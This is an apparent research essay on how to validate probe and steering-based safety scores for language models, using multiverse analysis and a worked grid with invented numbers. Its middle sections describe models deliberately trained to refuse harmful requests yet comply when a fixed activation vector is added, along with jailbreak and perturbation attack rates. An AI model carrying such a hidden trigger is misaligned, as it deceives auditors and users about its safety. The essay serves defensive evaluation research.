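Nobody knows the true safety of a real model, so researchers have to test a score on cases they build themselves. Klabunde and colleagues did this for similarity measures in *ReSi* by training groups of networks to differ in a known way. They also checked whether networks that give different outputs get lower similarity scores.

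Researchers could test a refusal score similarly by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the refusals in a training set with harmful answers, fine-tuning a copy of the model on each version, and checking that the score falls as the percentage rises. Another copy, trained to write in a different style but refuse as before, should keep the original model's score. If its score drops too, the score responds to fine-tuning in general.

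### Reading activations and changing them

A score that passes such tests may still only reflect information that the model does not use. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of claim, using refusal as an example. Evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. If a layer's activations predict refusals, one may say that refusal can be read from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, one may say that this intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions. The strongest kind, a counterfactual claim, concerns a single case, such as which change would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak that succeeded.

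In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and judged that readers could take 53.5% of the claims as stronger than the evidence supports. When they had eight language models classify the claims, that share ranged from 34% to 66%. Their coding rules treat "encodes" as one of the strongest verbs, but their checklist for authors treats it as one of the weakest.

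Two models can have similarly accurate probes but respond differently to intervention. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports almost perfect probes at every layer of both Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Intervening along a single direction worked in Chameleon but not in BAGEL, where even removing a larger set of directions had no selective effect on the spatial property under study.

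Adding a refusal direction may make a model refuse even if the model normally refuses by another route, so researchers should also remove the direction and check whether refusals stop. In the Llama-3-8B model trained on refusal examples, for instance, removing the direction eliminated only 6% of refusals.

### Models that refuse until someone perturbs them

Many studies validate an internal score by its agreement with behaviour. Jiang and colleagues showed what this can miss by training two new versions of each of three small chat models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B). One version openly answered harmful requests. The other, which they call dissociated, refused them as the original did, but complied when the researchers added a fixed vector to its activations at one middle layer. The vector pointed from the original model's average activation on harmful requests to that of the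 openly harmful model, and was 6% as long as a typical activation.

The table compares each original model with its dissociated version (original / dissociated). Percentages are shares of harmful requests answered.

| Test | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
| Optimised perturbation at the middle layer | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| Random perturbation of the same size | 1% / 0% | 5% / 1% | 12% / 7% |
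| Fixed vector added at the middle layer | 0% / 96% | 8% / 83% | 17% / 88% |
| Steps of harmful fine-tuning until 80% compliance | 10 / 5 | 16.7 / 5 | 25 / 5 |

On direct requests, the dissociated models look at least as safe as the originals. They look less safe when the fixed vector is applied, but Jiang and colleagues had trained them to respond to it. The optimised perturbation is better evidence, because the search for it did not use that vector's direction. The random perturbations show that the models are not fragile in every direction. At four times the original strength, however, even a random direction made the dissociated Qwen model comply with up to 92% of requests, so an intervention needs a random control at every strength.

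A test using internal activations also failed to separate the original models from their dissociated versions. Jiang and colleagues trained a probe on each original model to distinguish refusals from harmful answers, using average activations over the answer, and applied it unchanged to the dissociated version. AUROC was about 1.0 for both. The task was easy, although they describe the probe as strong. Refusals tend to use stock phrases, so a classifier that saw only the text would probably have done nearly as well. The result shows that the dissociated model still processes the two kinds of answer differently, but it is weak evidence of how easily one can make the model comply.

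The result was completely different at the last token of the prompt. There, Jiang and colleagues placed activations on a scale where the original model's average is 0 and the openly harmful model's is 1. At the middle layer, the dissociated models scored 0.98 to 0.99, even on prompts they then refused. These high scores are unsurprising, because training had deliberately pulled the models' activations towards the harmful model's at this position. But whether an internal reading found anything depended on the choice of token and reference model. An auditor needs a harmful reference model to build this scale. With only the original model, the auditor could have seen that the activations had moved a long way, but not that they had moved towards harm.

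Suppose models A and B both comply with 2% of harmful requests, but a small perturbation breaks only B. A score that matches behaviour perfectly gives both models the same value, so it misses this difference. A score that detects B's fragility gives B a lower value, which counts as an error when the score is compared with attack success rate (ASR). Researchers who choose a layer or a calibration constant to maximise agreement with ASR will therefore tend to reject the more informative score. However, a low score in a well-behaved model is not enough to establish hidden fragility, because the score may be wrong. Checking this requires intervening on the model.

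Whether behavioural tests can certify this kind of robustness seems to depend on the test, although Jiang and colleagues conclude that they cannot. They tried only 15 simple jailbreak prompts, and the dissociated Llama model complied with five while the original complied with none. The automated attack GCG, which changes only the text of the prompt, succeeded on 52% of 25 requests against the dissociated model and 16% against the original. This stronger attack could thus detect the weakness from behaviour alone, but they tried it only on Llama.

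The experiment also does not show that such models are common. Jiang and colleagues found only one sign of a direction-specific weakness in four released chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 16 of 60 harmful requests after a push away from refusal along its own refusal direction, and with 8 after a push in a random direction.

### Four claims and what they require

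How many of these checks are necessary depends on what one wants to claim.

| Check | One checkpoint | Change between checkpoints | Ranking across families | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cases and simple baselines | Required | Required | Required in each family | Required |
| Comparability of reference and target | Only for a borrowed direction or probe | Required | Required | Only for a borrowed direction or probe |
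| Other settings | Nearby layers, new prompts | Same settings on both checkpoints, then several others | Several references, layers and token positions | Several references, layers and token positions |
| Interventions with random controls | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Adaptive attacks, new situations, further training | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required |

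A typical claim about one checkpoint is that a linear probe can read harmfulness from layer 16 of a certain model. If the probe was trained on that model, there is no second model to compare. The main risks are that the probe has learned wording instead of harmfulness, or that layer 16 was a lucky choice. Baselines and prompts from another source can reveal the first problem, and results from nearby layers can reveal the second. The claim does not require an intervention because it concerns only what can be read from the model. An operator who wants to flag harmful requests may need only a probe that passes these checks and a properly set threshold. Any claim that the model uses the information does require an intervention.

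To support a claim about change, researchers need to measure both checkpoints with the same prompts, chat template, layer and token position. Refitting the probe on the later checkpoint helps to show whether the information has been lost or is just represented differently. Researchers also need to know how much the score changes when the property does not. For example, if AUROC falls by 0.06 after the fine-tuning under study and by 0.05 after equally long training on harmless text that leaves refusals intact, most of the drop is not specific to safety. A claim that the model has become less safe also requires measuring its answers.

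A ranking across families depends more on the choice of settings. The families' representations share no coordinates, and the models differ in depth, template and tokens, so a single rule for choosing settings can favour one family by accident. Validation within each family cannot rule this out, so a researcher has to check the ranking on pairs of models from different families that were not used in calibration. Each family also needs several references, because scores based on a single one can be wrong for models that refuse in a different way, as happened when the Refusal Alignment Score used the official Gemma model as its reference.

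A claim about alignment concerns what a model will do in untested situations, including when someone tries to make it misbehave. The dissociated models show why static scores are not enough to support such a claim, even when they agree with behaviour. Interventions test whether the property affects the model's answers, and attacks and further training test how easily it breaks down. The claim also has to be about the property that was measured. A refusal score can at most support a claim about refusal, because a model that robustly refuses harmful requests may still deceive its users.

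### A grid of 60 results

Researchers in other sciences also have to choose among many reasonable settings. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) proposed analysing every version of a dataset that reasonable processing choices could produce. A related method, the specification curve, plots the results from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) applied it to a study that had linked feminine hurricane names to more deaths. Across 1,728 reasonable versions of the analysis, most estimates were in the reported direction, but only 37 were statistically significant.

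*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) brought the approach to machine learning. It found that claims about which training algorithm works best depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights.

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants to know whether model A separates harmful from harmless requests better than model B, which belongs to the same family. The researcher takes a direction from each of four reference models (the official chat model, two fine-tunes of it and the base model) and uses it at five layers and three token positions. Each of the $4 \times 5 \times 3 = 60$ settings gives one AUROC for A and one for B. The table shows A's lead over B, in hundredths of AUROC, for each reference model, layer and token position, averaged over the other two choices.

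| Choice | Average lead for each option | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Official 11, first fine-tune 9, second fine-tune 7, base −3 | 80% |
| Layer | 2, 6, 8, 8, 6 | 13% |
| Token position | 8, 6, 4 | 7% |

The average lead over all 60 settings is 6. To keep the example simple, assume that the effects of the three choices add up. The lead in any setting is then 6 plus the difference that each option makes. With the base model as reference, the first layer and the third token position, it is

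$$6 + (-3 - 6) + (2 - 6) + (4 - 6) = -9$$

This is A's worst case, and its best is a lead of 15. A leads in 47 of the 60 settings (78%), and all 13 exceptions use the base model as reference.

The last column shows how much of the variance between results comes from each choice. The variance of the four reference averages is 29, and the variance of all 60 leads is 36.5, so the reference accounts for $29/36.5 \approx 80\%$. In a real grid, the three shares would usually add up to less than 100%, because a layer's effect can depend on the reference. The shares also depend on which options the researcher includes. Without the base model, the reference's share would fall to 26%.

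To measure rank agreement, suppose the researcher adds models C, D and E and ranks all five by their average AUROC under each reference.

| Reference | Ranking, best first | Rank correlation with the official model's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Official chat model | A, B, C, D, E | 1 |
| First fine-tune | A, B, C, E, D | 0.9 |
| Second fine-tune | A, C, B, D, E | 0.9 |
| Base model | B, D, A, E, C | 0.3 |

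The average rank correlation across all six pairs of reference models is 0.48. This average is misleading because the three chat models agree closely with each other (0.8 to 0.9), while the base model hardly agrees with any of them (−0.1 to 0.3). Reporting the correlation for each pair is better.

*IPMAN* (2026) similarly distinguishes between reading such an analysis for an overall estimate and reading it for the effects of particular choices, and argues that current plotting methods are poorly suited to the second. For safety measurements, the second reading is usually more useful because, as here, it can show that the dispute is about the base model and hardly about the layer.

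### Why the results are not independent

All 60 results use the same two models and the same test prompts, and each of the four references supplies 15 of them, so A's 47 leads should not be counted as 47 independent pieces of evidence. If the results were independent and A and B were equally good, A would lead in 47 or more about six times in a million. Counting each reference once, A leads with three out of four. The chance of at least three heads in four coin tosses is 5/16, or 31%.

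If the errors in $n$ results have an average correlation of $\rho$ with each other, their mean is about as precise as the mean of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent results. With 60 results and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 2.

Simonsohn and colleagues therefore use resampling to test all the results together. In the example, the researcher could draw a new sample from the test prompts, allowing repeats, recompute all 60 leads, and do this 1,000 times. The variation in the average lead across these samples would reflect how strongly the results are correlated. This accounts for the limited number of prompts, but not for the choice of references, because the four were hand-picked rather than randomly sampled.

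For the same reason, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, warn against treating how often a result appears as the probability that it is correct. Adding four more fine-tunes for which A always leads would raise A's share from 78% to 89%, but if they were near-copies of the official model, they would add almost no evidence. Short and colleagues recommend measuring how similar the versions of the data are and reporting this with the results.

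### What a grid costs

Measuring at more layers and token positions takes little extra computation, because a single pass through a model produces the activations at every layer and every prompt token. This partly answers the objection that few teams have the resources to make 60 measurements where they used to make one. The example needs one set of passes for each of the four references and five targets, or nine sets in total. Storing 15 activations of 4,096 numbers for each of 400 prompts takes about 50 megabytes per model at two bytes per number.

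References take more work when someone has to train them, as Hsiung and colleagues did with their encoder. Interventions also take a lot of compute because the model has to generate answers. Testing 100 requests in all 60 settings, each with a random control, would require 12,000 answers per model, compared with 600 for three settings. It makes sense to compute the static scores for all 60 settings and intervene only at a few, chosen on separate prompts.

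If even the static grid is too large to run in full, Simonsohn et al. and Short et al. both allow running a sample of the settings. The researcher should draw the sample at random or by a rule fixed in advance, since a hand-picked subset brings back the original problem. A team that cannot run even a sample can still publish its result as a claim about one setting.

### Properties found in only one place

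A more serious objection to requiring agreement across all settings is that some properties exist only at certain layers or tokens. In the dissociated Gemma model, adding the harmful direction at layer 13 raised compliance from 0% to 96%, but adding it with the same relative strength at the other tested layers had no such effect. Anyone who required agreement across layers would have dismissed a serious weakness.

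Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, raise this problem for multiverse analysis in general. If an analysis involves five choices with two options each, and only one option is justified for each choice, only one of the 32 combinations is justified, and the other 31 can hide a real effect. They propose sorting options into those researchers can expect to be equivalent, those they cannot, and uncertain cases. Only equivalent options belong in a grid whose results should agree, and uncertain ones should go in an openly exploratory analysis.

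Activation measurements at two neighbouring layers may well be equivalent. But if the last token of the request encodes harmfulness and the last token of the template encodes refusal, measurements at these two positions are not equivalent and need separate grids.

Whether the base model belongs in the invented example's grid depends on what the directions are meant to represent. If they are meant to represent refusal, the base model is a poor reference because it may barely refuse. Without it, A leads in all 45 remaining settings, by at least 1. If they are meant to represent harmfulness, the base model belongs in the grid because it may already represent harmfulness, and A's lead is not robust. The researcher has to choose between these aims before seeing the results, because the choice determines whether A's lead is robust.

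A claim that a property exists in only one place can also be tested. If refusal is readable only at layers 14 to 16 and the last token, for example, repeating the measurement with other reference models and prompts should give the same location, and the score should be near its baseline elsewhere. If a researcher found that location by searching all 60 settings, the test needs prompts that weren't used in the search.

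### What to report

Several proposals from 2026 set out what interpretability studies should report. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists six standards for probing:

- control tasks;
- the simplest adequate probe;
- causal tests;
- trends across layers as well as the best score;
- a clear distinction between information that is present and information that the model uses;
- stability across random seeds and data splits.

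Joshi and colleagues ask authors to state the quantity they measured, the explanations they could not rule out, what they varied, and where the claim stops applying. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which covers AI evaluations in general, proposes reporting baselines, sensitivity analyses, valid and invalid interpretations, and any conditions that prevent comparison between models or reports.

These lists cover most of the checks in this section, but they give little guidance on reference models and token positions. The six probing standards mention neither, and Joshi and colleagues' examples of things to vary are prompt templates, random seeds and ways of removing a component. A paper that reports a safety measurement should also state the exact reference checkpoint, the layer and how layers are counted, the text of the token, and the data used to choose each setting.

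Studies can be impossible to compare when such details do not match. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues want shared guidelines, like those that biologists use for reporting gene-expression experiments, but they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Similarly, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates probing as reproducible, but only as "maybe" falsifiable and "maybe" able to predict new results.

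A careful summary of the invented grid could read: "With directions from three chat models, model A separated harmful from harmless requests better than model B in all 45 settings, by 0.01 to 0.15 in AUROC. With a direction from the base model, model B did better in 13 of 15 settings. We did not test whether either model's refusals depend on these directions."
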